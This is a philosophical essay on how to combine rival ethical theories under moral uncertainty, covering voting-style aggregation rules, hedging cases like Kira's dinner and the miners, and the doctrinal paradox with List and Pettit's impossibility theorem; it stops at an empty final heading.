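# When combining ethical theories yields a verdict that none of them accepts

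## What it is to combine ethical theories

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which basic moral principles are correct, rather than about the facts. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, introduce it with the example of Alice, who has £20 to spend. She could eat at a pleasant restaurant, or she could pay for four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Even if she knows exactly what the money would do either way, she may not know whether she has a duty to give it away, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

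Someone in Alice's position usually finds several ethical theories at least partly believable. An ethical theory, as the term is used here, is any view that sorts, ranks or scores a person's options. Combining theories means giving each of them some weight in a single decision. It is more common to settle on one theory, such as Kantianism, and ignore the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a seventeenth-century debate about how to act under moral uncertainty. Jansenists held that one must avoid any action with even a small probability of being wrong, while their Jesuit opponents allowed an action if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Philosophers returned to the question only toward the end of the twentieth century.

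Some philosophers deny that there is anything to combine. Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman hold that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles, whatever she believes about them. Harman argues that if it depended on her beliefs, ignorance of basic morality would excuse wrongdoing, and she thinks it does not. The usual reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, is that nobody can look up the true principles and everybody has to decide anyway. That does not refute Harman, since there may well be a sense of "ought" that works as she describes, but people still face the practical question of how to decide without knowing the true principles. MacAskill and colleagues phrase this question in a way that avoids the dispute. They call one option more appropriate than another if a rational and morally conscientious person with the same options and beliefs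 would prefer it. A verdict in this sense is a claim about what it is sensible to choose given one's doubts, and it can be good even if the option later turns out to have been wrong.

### What a theory supplies

A credence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a person assigns to a theory being correct. Her credences in rival theories sum to 1, and each theory's credence is also its voting weight. Hardly anyone knows her own credences to two decimal places. MacAskill and colleagues use exact figures for convenience and think that their arguments would also work with vague ones.

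An ethical theory can judge options in three ways. The least informative is to sort them into permissible and impermissible. A ranking also orders them from best to worst. Scores also show how much better one option is than another, whether slightly or far better.

Utilitarianism, on which the best option is the one with the greatest total well-being, can supply scores, and MacAskill and colleagues explain where the distances between them come from. Suppose that, on some version of the theory, saving one person for certain is exactly as good as a coin toss between saving two people and saving nobody. Then the step from saving one to saving two must be as large as the step from saving none to saving one, because otherwise the coin toss would be better or worse than the sure thing. Judgments about gambles fix the ratios between distances but not a zero or a unit, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit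 measure the same temperatures with different zeros and units.

Many theories give no such distances. On Kant's ethics, as MacAskill and colleagues read it, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but neither gap is definitely wider than the other, nor are they definitely equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets Kant's theory as only sorting acts into those that satisfy the Categorical Imperative (his supreme principle of morality) and those that violate it. So even the form of a theory's judgments, such as whether it ranks wrong acts, can depend on interpretation.

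The interpretation matters because each step, from scores to a ranking and from a ranking to a sorting, loses information. Scores of 10, 9 and 0 give the same ranking as scores of 10, 1 and 0. If only the best option counts as permissible, they also give the same sorting. A method that uses only sortings therefore can't distinguish a theory on which the second option is nearly ideal from one on which it is nearly worthless.

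An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns the theories' judgments and the credences into one verdict. Most of the proposed rules come from the study of elections.

### Theories in the place of voters

Social choice theory, a branch of economics and philosophy, studies how to turn many people's preferences into one group decision. MacAskill and colleagues propose applying the whole framework to ethical theories. Each theory replaces a voter, its ranking replaces the voter's preferences, and an aggregation rule replaces the election procedure. This approach is attractive because economists have spent decades proving what election procedures can and cannot do. Most of those proofs concern only lists of rankings, so they also hold when the rankings belong to theories.

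The analogy with voting is only loose, though, because theories have no interests. A voter who loses every election has a complaint against her neighbours, but no one wrongs utilitarianism by always rejecting its verdicts. Arguments for a voting rule that appeal to fairness between voters therefore need a different justification before they apply to theories. Voters can also be entitled to their interests even when those interests conflict, whereas at least one of two rival theories must be false. Someone who combines theories is trying to act well on conflicting evidence rather than to settle a dispute between parties, and the votes are a way of organising that evidence.

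MacAskill and colleagues note two further differences between voting and combining theories. Citizens normally get one vote each and theories do not, but weighting each theory by the person's credence in it easily solves this. They worry more about the second difference. Social choice theorists generally assume that every voter supplies the same kind of input, such as a ranking, while a morally uncertain person may get scores from one theory and a ranking from another, with no units comparable across theories. The electorate also changes differently, because a good argument can shift a person's credences, and a sensible aggregation rule has to respond sensibly to that shift.

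### Kira's Dinner

A small case shows most easily how much the choice of rule matters. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She divides her credence among four views. Human Welfare says that only human well-being counts. Under Vertebrate Welfare, the well-being of pigs counts too, and that of clams is negligible. Under Animal Welfare, all animals count, including clams. Under No Pork, eating pork is never permissible. The three welfare views are forms of utilitarianism, and each permits only the best option.

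| | Human Welfare (0.40) | Vertebrate Welfare (0.30) | Animal Welfare (0.10) | No Pork (0.20) | Credence that the dish is permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | permissible | no | no | no | 0.40 |
| Linguine with clams | no | permissible | no | permissible | 0.50 |
| Lentil curry | no | no | permissible | permissible | 0.30 |

My Favourite Theory is the rule of following the theory in which one has the highest credence. Kira has the highest credence in Human Welfare, so under this rule she orders the pork pie, although she is 60 per cent sure that eating it is wrong.

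My Favourite Option is the rule of choosing the option most likely to be permissible, taking every theory into account. It selects the linguine, which has a 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50 probability of being permissible.

An option's expected choiceworthiness is its score on each theory, multiplied by the credence in that theory and summed, and the corresponding rule picks the option with the highest total. Kira's case comes without scores, so Newberry and Ord say only that this rule would plausibly pick the lentil curry. The three welfare views share a unit, since all of them count Kira's own enjoyment. The extra pleasure of the linguine over the curry counts on views with a combined credence of 0.80, while the harm to the clams counts only on Animal Welfare, at 0.10. No Pork permits both dishes, and if it scores them equally, the curry beats the linguine when the harm to the clams is more than eight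 times the extra pleasure. When the curry is compared with the pork pie, Kira's extra pleasure in the pie again counts at 0.80, but the harm to the pig counts at 0.40. On the welfare views alone, the curry therefore wins when the harm is more than twice the pleasure, and No Pork can only add to its lead. It looks safe to assume that the harm to the pig is that large. This is less clear for the clams, and someone who thought that clams suffer very little, even granting that their suffering matters, could apply the same rule and choose the linguine.

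The moral parliament is an imagined assembly in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence, and the appropriate option is the one the assembly endorses. Kira's parliament has a hundred members, split 40, 30, 10 and 20. If they voted between the linguine and the curry without negotiating, the linguine would win by 70 to 10, with the No Pork delegates indifferent. But Newberry and Ord let the delegates negotiate first, and expect them to agree on the curry, because sixty delegates firmly oppose the pie, ten firmly oppose the linguine, and nobody strongly objects to the curry. Newberry and Ord offer this as the most plausible outcome and do not claim to derive it.

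So two of the four rules probably choose the curry, the dish that Kira thinks least likely to be permissible. This is less troubling than it sounds, because on Human Welfare and Vertebrate Welfare the curry is only a slightly less pleasant dinner, and "impermissible" is a strong word for that. My Favourite Option treats that slight shortfall the same as the slaughter of a pig, because it uses only each theory's sorting of the dishes into permissible and impermissible.

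My Favourite Theory has the same flaw and another of its own, since its results depend on how one counts theories. Newberry and Ord imagine a person with credence 0.90 in utilitarianism and 0.10 in egoism, the view that each person ought to pursue her own good. If she divides utilitarianism into ten equally likely versions, each has a credence of 0.09, and egoism becomes her favourite theory. She must then do what egoism requires even where all ten versions forbid it.

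Only the rule for combining Kira's theories changed between the pie, the linguine and the curry. Newberry and Ord point out that all four rules can run inside the same imagined parliament. My Favourite Theory gives absolute power to the largest party. Under My Favourite Option, each delegate approves every option that is permissible on her theory, without voting strategically or making deals. Under expected choiceworthiness, the delegates score the options honestly, and the option with the highest total wins.

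If the rule for combining theories matters this much, a person may reasonably be unsure which rule to use, then unsure how to combine the rules, and so on. Weatherson thinks this regress is fatal to the whole project. Philip Trammell has shown that, under moderately strong assumptions, the competing rules come to agree at higher levels. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this would make the regress less alarming if real people's doubts often satisfy those assumptions.

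### Three theories and no majority

Kira's case depends on how much is at stake. A rule can also go wrong by ignoring how theories rank the options, and MacAskill and colleagues give an example. Julia is a judge who is very confident that a murder defendant is innocent. If she acquits him today, a crowd outside will riot and several people will die. She can convict, acquit or call for a retrial, which would very likely calm the crowd and lead to an acquittal later. Her credences are 0.35 in a form of utilitarianism (convict, then retrial, then acquit), 0.34 in common-sense morality (retrial, then acquit, then convict) and 0.31 in a deontological theory, on which some acts are wrong whatever good they do (acquit, then retrial, then convict). My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option both have her convict an innocent man because utilitarianism leads common-sense morality by one percentage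 point. Yet she is certain that a retrial is at least second best. In pairwise votes weighted by her credences, a retrial beats conviction by 0.65 to 0.35 and acquittal by 0.69 to 0.31.

The following three theories, with roughly the credences given, are enough to cause most of the problems that voting can. Let T1 be utilitarianism, with credence 0.40. Let T2, with 0.35, be a rights-based theory, on which some ways of treating a person are wrong even when they would raise total well-being. Let T3, with 0.25, be a contractualist theory, on which an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. No theory has a majority, but any two together do (0.75 for T1 and T2, 0.65 for T1 and T3, and 0.60 for T2 and T3). The same holds for any three credences that are each below one half, so within that range the exact figures affect sums of scores but not the results of majority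 votes.

Each of the three theories has serious defenders. Can a reasonable rule for combining such theories still give a verdict that none of them accepts? The verdict might be a set of judgments that cannot all be true, an option that every theory ranks below another available one, or an option that is disastrous according to all of them.

In a single decision, the two crudest rules, My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option, avoid the worst of this because they always pick an option that is permissible on at least one theory. But they can fail over a series of decisions. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, constructs cases in which a person who follows either rule at every step carries out a plan that, according to every theory in which she has any credence, has a lower expected moral value than another plan open to her. He had defended My Favourite Theory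 in print with Olle Torpman eight years earlier, but gave it up because of these cases.

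## When a verdict that no theory ranks first is a mistake

The complaint that no theory accepts a verdict can mean five different things:

- no theory ranks the chosen option first;
- every theory calls the option impermissible;
- the option is dominated, so every theory ranks it below one and the same available alternative;
- every theory finds the option catastrophic, because its value falls below the level that the theory treats as disaster;
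- the judgments behind the choice contradict one another.

Only domination and contradiction show that something has clearly gone wrong. The other three are warning signs, and a sensible choice can have all three.

On a maximising theory, only the best available option is permissible, so any option ranked lower is impermissible. MacAskill and colleagues define permissibility this way for most of their book. Other theories don't equate being permissible with ranking first. A theory that permits any option that is good enough may permit one it ranks third, and a theory that allows for tragic dilemmas may forbid every option, including the one it ranks first.

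No theory ranks a dominated option first, but an option can fail to rank first on every theory without being dominated. C is dominated only if there is a single option that all the theories rank above it. One theory may rank only A above C, while another ranks only B above C.

Whether an option is catastrophic depends on how bad it is, whatever its rank. When every option is terrible, even one that all the theories rank first can be catastrophic on all of them. An excellent option can be dominated by one that is slightly better. Contradiction is a property of a set of judgments rather than of an option. An assembly that accepts "every lie is wrong", "this reply would be a lie" and "this reply is not wrong" has contradicted itself, even if most of its members think the reply is acceptable.

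Choosing a dominated option is a mistake because a single alternative is better whichever of the theories is true. MacAskill and colleagues also object to a weaker form of domination, in which the alternative is better on some theories and equal on the rest. In their example, Jane can order foie gras or a vegetarian risotto, and would enjoy them equally. She thinks it most plausible that animal welfare has no moral value, but she is not sure. The foie gras ties for first place on the view she favours, but MacAskill and colleagues still think it clearly inappropriate for her to order it.

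### Drugs, floodgates and theories

The argument for sometimes choosing what no theory ranks first starts from uncertainty about facts. MacAskill and colleagues retell an example by the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor, Susan, thinks her patient is equally likely to have either of two conditions. Each condition has a drug that cures it completely but kills anyone with the other. A third drug almost completely cures both. Susan can't find out more, and she should surely prescribe the third drug, although she knows that one of the others would do better. In Jackson's original, quoted in Mason's *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, the patient has only a minor skin complaint, which makes gambling with his life look even worse.

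Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, gives a similar case, citing Donald Regan. Floodwater is rising in a mine, and ten trapped miners are equally likely to be in shaft A or shaft B. There is time to close one gate.

| | Saved if the miners are in shaft A | Saved if they are in shaft B | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close gate 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Close gate 2 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Close gate 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

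Parfit thinks we ought to close gate 3. He calls an act objectively right if it is what a person ought to do knowing all the relevant facts, and subjectively right if it is what she ought to do given what she has reason to believe. Closing gate 3 is subjectively right but certain to be objectively wrong, since one of the other gates would save an extra life. He uses the case to argue against the idea that the subjectively right act is the one most likely to be objectively right. My Favourite Option applies much the same idea to theories, and the same objection applies to it.

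To get the moral version, put two theories, P and Q, in place of the two shafts and multiply the numbers by ten.

| | Theory P (0.5) | Theory Q (0.5) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| C | 90 | 90 | 90 |

C is a hedge, an option that no theory ranks first but that is not dominated. If P and Q are maximising theories, both forbid it. C falls short of the best option by 10 whichever theory is true, while a wrong guess between A and B falls short by 100. C also stays ahead over a wide range of credences, since A overtakes it only when the credence in P exceeds 0.9, and B only when the credence in Q does.

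This defence does not apply to every hedge. If C scored 40 on both theories, neither A nor B would dominate it, but its expected score would be 40, compared with 50 for each of them. Even a coin toss between A and B would have a higher expected score than C on each theory.

MacAskill and colleagues give a more concrete case. Susan now has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, Anne, a human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. The whole vial would bring Anne to a welfare of 50 or Charlotte to 100, and half each would bring both to 49. Susan is sure that the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare that counts. She has 0.5 credence that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and 0.5 that it counts as much as human welfare. Giving everything to Anne scores 50 on both views, so its expected value is 50. Giving everything to Charlotte scores 0 on the first view and 100 on the second, so its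 expected value is also 50. Splitting the vial scores 49 on the first and 98 on the second, so its expected value is 73.5. The split is slightly wrong on both views, but it is the only choice that does not risk a grave wrong.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that Susan can believe, without contradicting herself, that splitting the drug is wrong and that she ought to split it, because "ought" has two senses here. Splitting is not what she ought to do according to any first-order theory she considers, but it is what she ought to do given her doubts about those theories. They point out that deciding to split the drug does not make Susan less confident in the two views that forbid it, as it would have to if "ought" had only one sense. Anyone checking a verdict for contradictions needs to distinguish the two senses, or every hedge will seem incoherent.

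### When every theory finds the choice catastrophic

Now suppose that the options are much worse, and that each theory treats anything below −50 as a disaster.

| | Theory P (0.5) | Theory Q (0.5) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1000 | −500 |
| B | −1000 | 0 | −500 |
| C | −100 | −100 | −100 |

C is the only option that is catastrophic on both theories, since A is catastrophic only on Q and B only on P. Yet C is undominated and has by far the highest expected value.

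This is the previous table with every score multiplied by ten and then reduced by 1,000. Because such scores have no natural zero, a rule that maximises expected choiceworthiness ranks the options the same way in both cases. Anyone who accepts the hedge at 90 and rejects it at −100 must therefore think that the disaster line matters in its own right. The miners case makes this hard to believe. If a thousand people were underground instead of ten, and the other figures were scaled up to match, closing Gate 3 would let a hundred people die for certain. That is a catastrophe by any standard, but closing the gate would be as clearly right as before.

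A serious objection to choosing C is that it makes a catastrophe certain, whereas A and B each leave an even chance of avoiding one. A person who wanted above all to avoid catastrophe would therefore choose A or B, but she would be treating a loss of 100 as no better than a loss of 1,000. Some theories may hold that once things are that bad, further losses hardly matter. If so, the scores in the table are wrong for those theories, and C should get something like −900 on each. Its expectation would then be −900, against −500 for A and B, so expected scores would favor A or B without any special rule about disasters. A person can also impose a floor that forbids catastrophic options outright, but in this example it would forbid C on both theories and leave her with the two gambles.

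When both theories agree that an option is catastrophic, that is still a good reason to stop and check the list for missing options. C is undominated only in comparison with A and B. A fourth option that scored −60 on both theories would dominate C, even though it would also be catastrophic on both.

### Philosophers who reject hedging

In *Rationality and Moral Risk* (2017), Tarsney defends hedging from critics who follow My Favourite Theory and from those who think that moral beliefs are irrelevant to what a person ought to do.

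The usual argument for sticking to one theory is that the scores of different theories have no common unit. Gustafsson uses the example of a choice between an option worth 5 on one theory and 1 on another, and an option worth 4 on both. Preferring the second option because it gives up 1 to gain 3 assumes that a unit on one theory equals a unit on the other, and moral theories rarely include a way to convert between their units. Gustafsson notes that equating a unit of average well-being with a unit of total well-being would make average utilitarianism count for almost nothing in most choices, and other conversion rates look arbitrary. In *Against Moral Hedging*, Nissan-Rozen (2015) gives a counterexample to maximising expected moral value, and to a larger family of rules, and traces the failure to the false assumption that such comparisons are meaningful.

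How much this damages the hedge depends on the numbers. If one unit on Q is worth k units on P, then at equal credences the options A, B and C have totals of 100, 100k and 90 + 90k. C beats both A and B if k is between 1/9 and 9, so a very rough idea of the exchange rate is enough. This won't persuade someone who thinks there is not even a rough exchange rate. But at equal credences she has no favourite theory either, and if she tosses a coin to choose between A and B, the toss has an expected value of 50 on each theory, while C is worth 90 on each. That comparison is made within each theory, so it needs no exchange rate. It doesn't work against a person with 0.51 credence in P who simply chooses A. To argue against her, the defender of hedging does need some comparison between theories.

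MacAskill and colleagues also dispute the counterexample itself. They take Nissan-Rozen to argue that one cannot plausibly allow for both moral and factual uncertainty at once. They think the argument depends on a dominance principle that people should not find plausible if they are unsure how risk-averse morality requires them to be. So some principles called dominance principles are open to doubt, but the kind of domination defined above seems safe, because it compares the theories' overall rankings of the options, which already include each theory's treatment of risk.

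Some critics make the more radical objection that a person's moral beliefs are irrelevant to what they should do. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, calls her view Actualism because what matters is which moral theory is actually true. Beliefs about non-moral facts, such as where the miners are, still count, so Actualism is compatible with closing gate 3. Harman objects to hedging between moral views, and her best case against it concerns a father, Bob, who has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After listening to some conservative speeches, he has 0.10 credence that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong and 0.90 that he is morally required to teach Sue. He would then maximize expected choiceworthiness by refusing if the supposed wrong is more than nine times as bad as letting her down. Harman says that he should teach her,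 and that Sue could reasonably resent a refusal even if she knew his motive.

Harman's judgment about Bob is hard to dispute. Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, replies that the theory should use the credences a person ought to have on her evidence instead of the ones she happens to have. Parfit's definition of subjective rightness similarly doesn't let unreasonable beliefs justify an act. If a few speeches are poor evidence that women should not drive, Bob's credence ought to be far below 0.10, and a small enough credence removes the problem unless the supposed wrong is enormous. This doesn't fully answer Harman, because a person whose evidence supported a cruel view to degree 0.10 would still have to give it weight, and Harman would say that her victims could still resent her for doing so.

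The hedge, C, also fares worse than any other option on Harman's Actualism, because it is wrong if either P or Q is true, however modest the chooser's intentions. Choosing a dominated option is still a mistake on her view, provided that one of the theories under consideration is true, because the true theory then ranks that option below the alternative. She can disagree with MacAskill and colleagues about Jane's dinner, since there is nothing wrong with the foie gras if animal welfare has no value.

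Weatherson's main complaint, as MacAskill and colleagues present it, is that hedging is a kind of fetishism. A good person cares about the needy and about keeping her promises, but hedging seems to require her to care about rightness as such. They reply that she can care about both, and that someone who did not care at all whether her actions were wrong would be missing something. Weatherson himself allows that the risk of being cowardly or of free-riding can properly deter a person from an action. That is enough to allow hedging between, say, two views about whether kindness or honesty matters more.

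Weatherson also gives an example from self-interest. He says that a man who thinks looking at beautiful art is unlikely to do him any good makes no mistake if he walks home past a free gallery without going in. MacAskill and colleagues suspect that this example works only because the visit would take up an evening. They prefer the case of Rebecca, who is evenly divided between the view that a good life is a pleasant one and the view that it is one of self-realisation. She can choose a life of pure pleasure, a life of pure study, or a life that has all the pleasure of the first and all the study of the second except for one cocktail on the beach and one morning of contemplation. The mixed life is the obvious choice, though neither view ranks it first.

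Hedden (2016), in *Does mite make right?*, thinks the search for a theory of choice under moral uncertainty is doomed, partly because anyone who reasons well enough could in principle work out the moral truths, which is not so for many facts. But perfect reasoning would also reveal every digit of π. MacAskill and colleagues ask what someone who has not worked out the thousandth digit should pay for a bet that returns $1 if it is a 7. Ten cents seems right. They add that people may not know which kind of doubt they have. Someone unsure whether a chicken is a person, in the sense that would make eating it wrong, may have no idea whether she is missing a fact about chickens or a truth about ethics. If only doubts about facts mattered, she might have to find out which it was before deciding whether to eat chicken.

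### Knowingly doing what every theory forbids

Another objection is that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong, but someone who hedges does. Michael Zimmerman defends a constraint of this kind. MacAskill and colleagues think it seems plausible only because it resembles a better one, that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong *instead of something she believes to be right*. The two constraints usually agree, because someone who thinks one option is wrong can usually name another that she thinks is right. But Susan cannot, because she knows that splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both views and thinks each of the other options is equally likely to be right. MacAskill and colleagues add that she is not to blame for the small wrong, since she has done her best to find out what is right and is avoiding a serious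 wrong.

The stricter constraint would also stop people from paying even a trivial amount to improve their moral judgment. Suppose that Susan could pay $5 for a letter from her future self explaining what she will believe about chimpanzees after years of reflection, and why. She should obviously buy it and then act on it. But on the view that only humans count, paying and then treating Anne is worse than treating Anne straight away, and on the other view the same is true of Charlotte. Neither theory ranks buying the letter first, and if both are maximising theories, both forbid it. A rule against ever knowingly doing what every theory forbids would then prevent Susan from buying the letter.

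### A checklist for examining a verdict

1. Write down the judgments that support the verdict and check whether they can all be true together. Keep "wrong on this theory" separate from "sensible given these doubts". If a contradiction remains, find the judgment to give up before acting.
2. Compare the chosen option with each alternative in turn. If every theory prefers the same alternative, reject the chosen option.
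3. If no theory ranks the option first, or every theory forbids it, work out what it loses on each theory compared with that theory's favourite, and what it gains on the others. Reject the hedge if the gains, weighted by credence, do not cover the losses.
4. Change the credences and the exchange rate between theories within reasonable limits, and note where the verdict changes. For a credence that matters, ask whether the evidence supports it.
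5. If every theory finds the option catastrophic, check that the scores reflect what each theory really holds about disasters, and search for options missing from the list, including delay. If none turns up and the option still has the best expectation, the horror of it is no reason to choose a worse gamble.

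## Voting on the reasons or on the verdict

A majority vote can produce a contradiction even when every voter is consistent. In the best-known example, which Kornhauser and Sager describe in *The Many as One* (2004), three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, he is liable if and only if the parties had a valid contract and he breached it.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did he breach it? | Is he liable? |
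|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge Y | no | yes | no |
| Judge Z | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The defendant wins by two to one if the judges vote directly on liability, but loses if they vote on each issue and apply the law to the results. Kornhauser named this the doctrinal paradox in 1992, and it is also known as the discursive dilemma. List (2009) notes in *The theory of judgment aggregation* that Vacca had published a similar example in 1921. Premise-based voting means voting on the reasons and deducing the verdict, while verdict-based voting means voting directly on the verdict.

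The same thing can happen when theories replace the judges. Take utilitarianism (T1, credence 0.40), the rights-based theory (T2, 0.35) and the contractualist theory (T3, 0.25). Suppose for now that all three accept the doctrine that an act is permissible if and only if it violates no right and does not make things worse overall. A hospital could give its patients' anonymised records to medical researchers without asking the patients. The research would save a few lives, but a hundred thousand patients would feel slightly uneasy.

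On T1, small harms add up, and here they outweigh the lives saved. On T2 and T3, no number of such harms can outweigh a life, so the release makes things better. But T2, unlike T1 and T3, gives patients a right to decide who uses their records, even anonymised ones.

| | Violates no right | Does not make things worse | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 (0.40) | yes | no | no |
| T2 (0.35) | no | yes | no |
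| T3 (0.25) | yes | yes | yes |
| Credence in "yes" | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Premise-based voting permits the release because each condition has majority support. Verdict-based voting forbids it by 0.75 to 0.25. Someone who accepted all three majority results would believe that the release meets both conditions but is still impermissible, which contradicts the doctrine.

The release may not be a mistake, even if our credence that it is permissible is 0.25, because a good hedge can be impermissible on every theory, as splitting the drug was for Susan. With one more condition, however, premise-based voting leads to a choice that is much harder to defend.

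### Permitting what every theory forbids

In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) imagine three workers who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do it only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. One worker thinks the danger is slight, another thinks the guard would not work, and the third finds the loss unbearable, so all three vote against the sacrifice. Yet each condition has two votes out of three, so premise-based voting, which puts each condition to a separate vote, imposes a sacrifice that nobody supports.

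This becomes a moral case if the hospital's doctrine also requires that the people who bear an act's burdens share fairly in its benefits. On T3, the release fails this requirement because the patients bear the whole risk of a leak, while most of the people the release helps live elsewhere. The release meets the requirement on T1 and T2.

| | Violates no right | Does not make things worse | Burdens fairly shared | Permissible |
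|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 (0.40) | yes | no | yes | no |
| T2 (0.35) | no | yes | yes | no |
| T3 (0.25) | yes | yes | no | no |
| Credence in "yes" | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0 |

Every theory forbids the release, but premise-based voting permits it. If the hospital can keep the records to itself, and all three theories permit that, then every theory ranks keeping them above releasing them. The release is then dominated, so choosing it is a clear mistake. Checking for contradictions would not reveal the mistake, because the premise-based judgments are consistent with one another and with the doctrine.

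Voting on the reasons can permit an act that every theory forbids, even when each reason has a large majority. If an act must meet ten conditions to be permissible, each of ten equally credible theories could hold that it fails a different one. Each condition would then have 90 per cent support, although all ten theories would forbid the act.

### When the theories share no doctrine

The obvious objection is that judges all apply the same law, while ethical theories disagree about which conditions matter. A utilitarian does not think an act must pass a separate test about rights. The tables above count T1 as voting "yes, it violates no right", but only because T1 contains no such rights.

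If T1 abstains on rights because the question is empty on that theory, only T2 and T3 vote, and the claim that the release violates a right wins by 0.35 to 0.25. Premise-based voting then forbids the release, and the paradox disappears from both tables. So the objection does reveal a weakness. The result can depend on whether a theory votes on a question it treats as irrelevant, a problem that premise-based voting does not have in court.

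But a dispute about the test can itself produce the paradox. Kornhauser and Sager give the example of three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia and Lisa care only about the food; Patricia thinks the bistro's is better, and Lisa prefers the ribs. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food but cares only about convenience, so she chooses the bistro, which is around the corner. A majority wants to choose by quality and a majority thinks the ribs are better, yet a majority wants to go to the bistro.

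Kornhauser and Sager call this case paradoxical in form only, and think the friends should just go to the bistro. They reason that the friends are combining preferences, and people have the final say over their own preferences. Judgments are right or wrong by an outside standard, so making one does not make it true. Ethical theories supply judgments in this sense, so the conflict is harder to dismiss in their case.

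A person can allow for disputes about the doctrine by putting the connecting rule itself to the vote. Suppose a council stops the benefits of unemployed people who refuse to attend a training course. Under T2, this is coercion, and coercion is wrong. Under T1, it is also coercion, but coercion is permissible when it raises total well-being, as it does here. Under T3, coercion is wrong, but a condition attached to a benefit is not coercion if nobody could reasonably reject it, and nobody could reasonably reject this one.

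| | This is coercion | If it is coercion, it is wrong | It is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 (0.40) | yes | no | no |
| T2 (0.35) | yes | yes | yes |
| T3 (0.25) | no | yes | no |
| Credence in "yes" | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

The theories no longer share a doctrine, only elementary logic. The majority views are still jointly inconsistent, because one majority holds that the act is coercion, another that it is wrong if it is coercion, and a third that it is not wrong.

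List explains that majority voting can produce a contradiction as soon as the propositions and their negations include a minimally inconsistent set of three or more. A set is minimally inconsistent if it contradicts itself but would become consistent if any one member were dropped. A set of two is not enough, because any two majorities overlap, and a voter in the overlap would have to accept both halves of the contradiction. Three majorities need not have any voter in common, and in the coercion case no theory belongs to all three.

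### List and Pettit's theorem

Perhaps majority voting is just a poor rule. List and Pettit proved that many other rules fail for the same reason. They assume that each voter's judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed. A complete set contains each proposition under discussion or its negation, a consistent set never contains both, and a deductively closed set contains whatever follows from its members. They want the collective judgments to have these properties too. The propositions must include at least two independent ones, P and Q, together with "P and Q" and its negation. They then place three conditions on the aggregation rule:

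- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of judgments, provided that each voter's own judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which voter holds which judgments.
- Systematicity: the result on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and the same standard applies to all propositions.

No rule can meet all three conditions and always produce complete, consistent and deductively closed judgments.

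To prove this for three voters, suppose one accepts both P and Q, another accepts only P, and the third accepts only Q. Then P, Q and "not both P and Q" have two supporters each. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters counts, so the rule must accept all three propositions or none of them. Accepting all three is contradictory. If the rule accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", which implies P, but the rule has not accepted P.

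For a larger odd number of voters, List and Pettit add voters in pairs. One member of each pair accepts P and Q, and the other rejects both, so each of the three propositions gains one supporter and the same argument applies. With an even number, "P and Q" and its negation can have equal support, so the rule must accept both or neither.

Anonymity can apply even though a person gives her theories unequal weights. She can imagine a hundred delegates, 40 for T1, 35 for T2 and 25 for T3, each with one vote. Universal domain then requires the rule to work however the delegates are divided among the theories, which is reasonable because her credences may change.

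Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, dropped the anonymity condition, which made the delegates unnecessary. They showed that if a rule satisfies universal domain and systematicity, and always gives complete and consistent judgments, it is either a dictatorship or an inverse dictatorship. A dictatorship copies one fixed voter on everything, while an inverse dictatorship accepts exactly what one fixed voter rejects. The result holds whenever the propositions are "minimally connected", meaning that they include a minimally inconsistent set of at least three propositions, and also a minimally inconsistent set that becomes consistent when an even number of its members are negated. The coercion case meets both conditions, because "coercion", "if coercion, then wrong" and "not wrong" contradict one another, but negating "coercion" and "not wrong" removes the contradiction.

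Unequal credences therefore don't avoid the problem. A person with fixed credences who wants to hold every proposition to the same standard and never contradict herself has to either follow a single theory about everything, as My Favourite Theory prescribes, or always reverse one theory's verdicts, which would be perverse.

Dietrich and List also proved a version without the uniform standard. The rule can require a bare majority for one proposition and unanimity for another, as long as the result on each depends only on the votes on it. If the result must also include every proposition that all voters accept, the only possible rules are dictatorships. This version applies only to propositions with tighter logical connections. Propositions that rank three or more options have these connections, and Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining strict rankings follows as a special case.

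The coercion propositions do not, so other rules are possible for them. One accepts "this is coercion" only if every theory does, and accepts each of the other two propositions if at least one theory does. This rule can't produce the contradiction, because if it accepts both "this is coercion" and "if it is coercion, it is wrong", then some theory accepts both and therefore also accepts "it is wrong", so the rule accepts it too. But the rule counts an act as wrong whenever any theory does, however little credence that theory has, which is more or less the Jansenist position again.

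### The ways out

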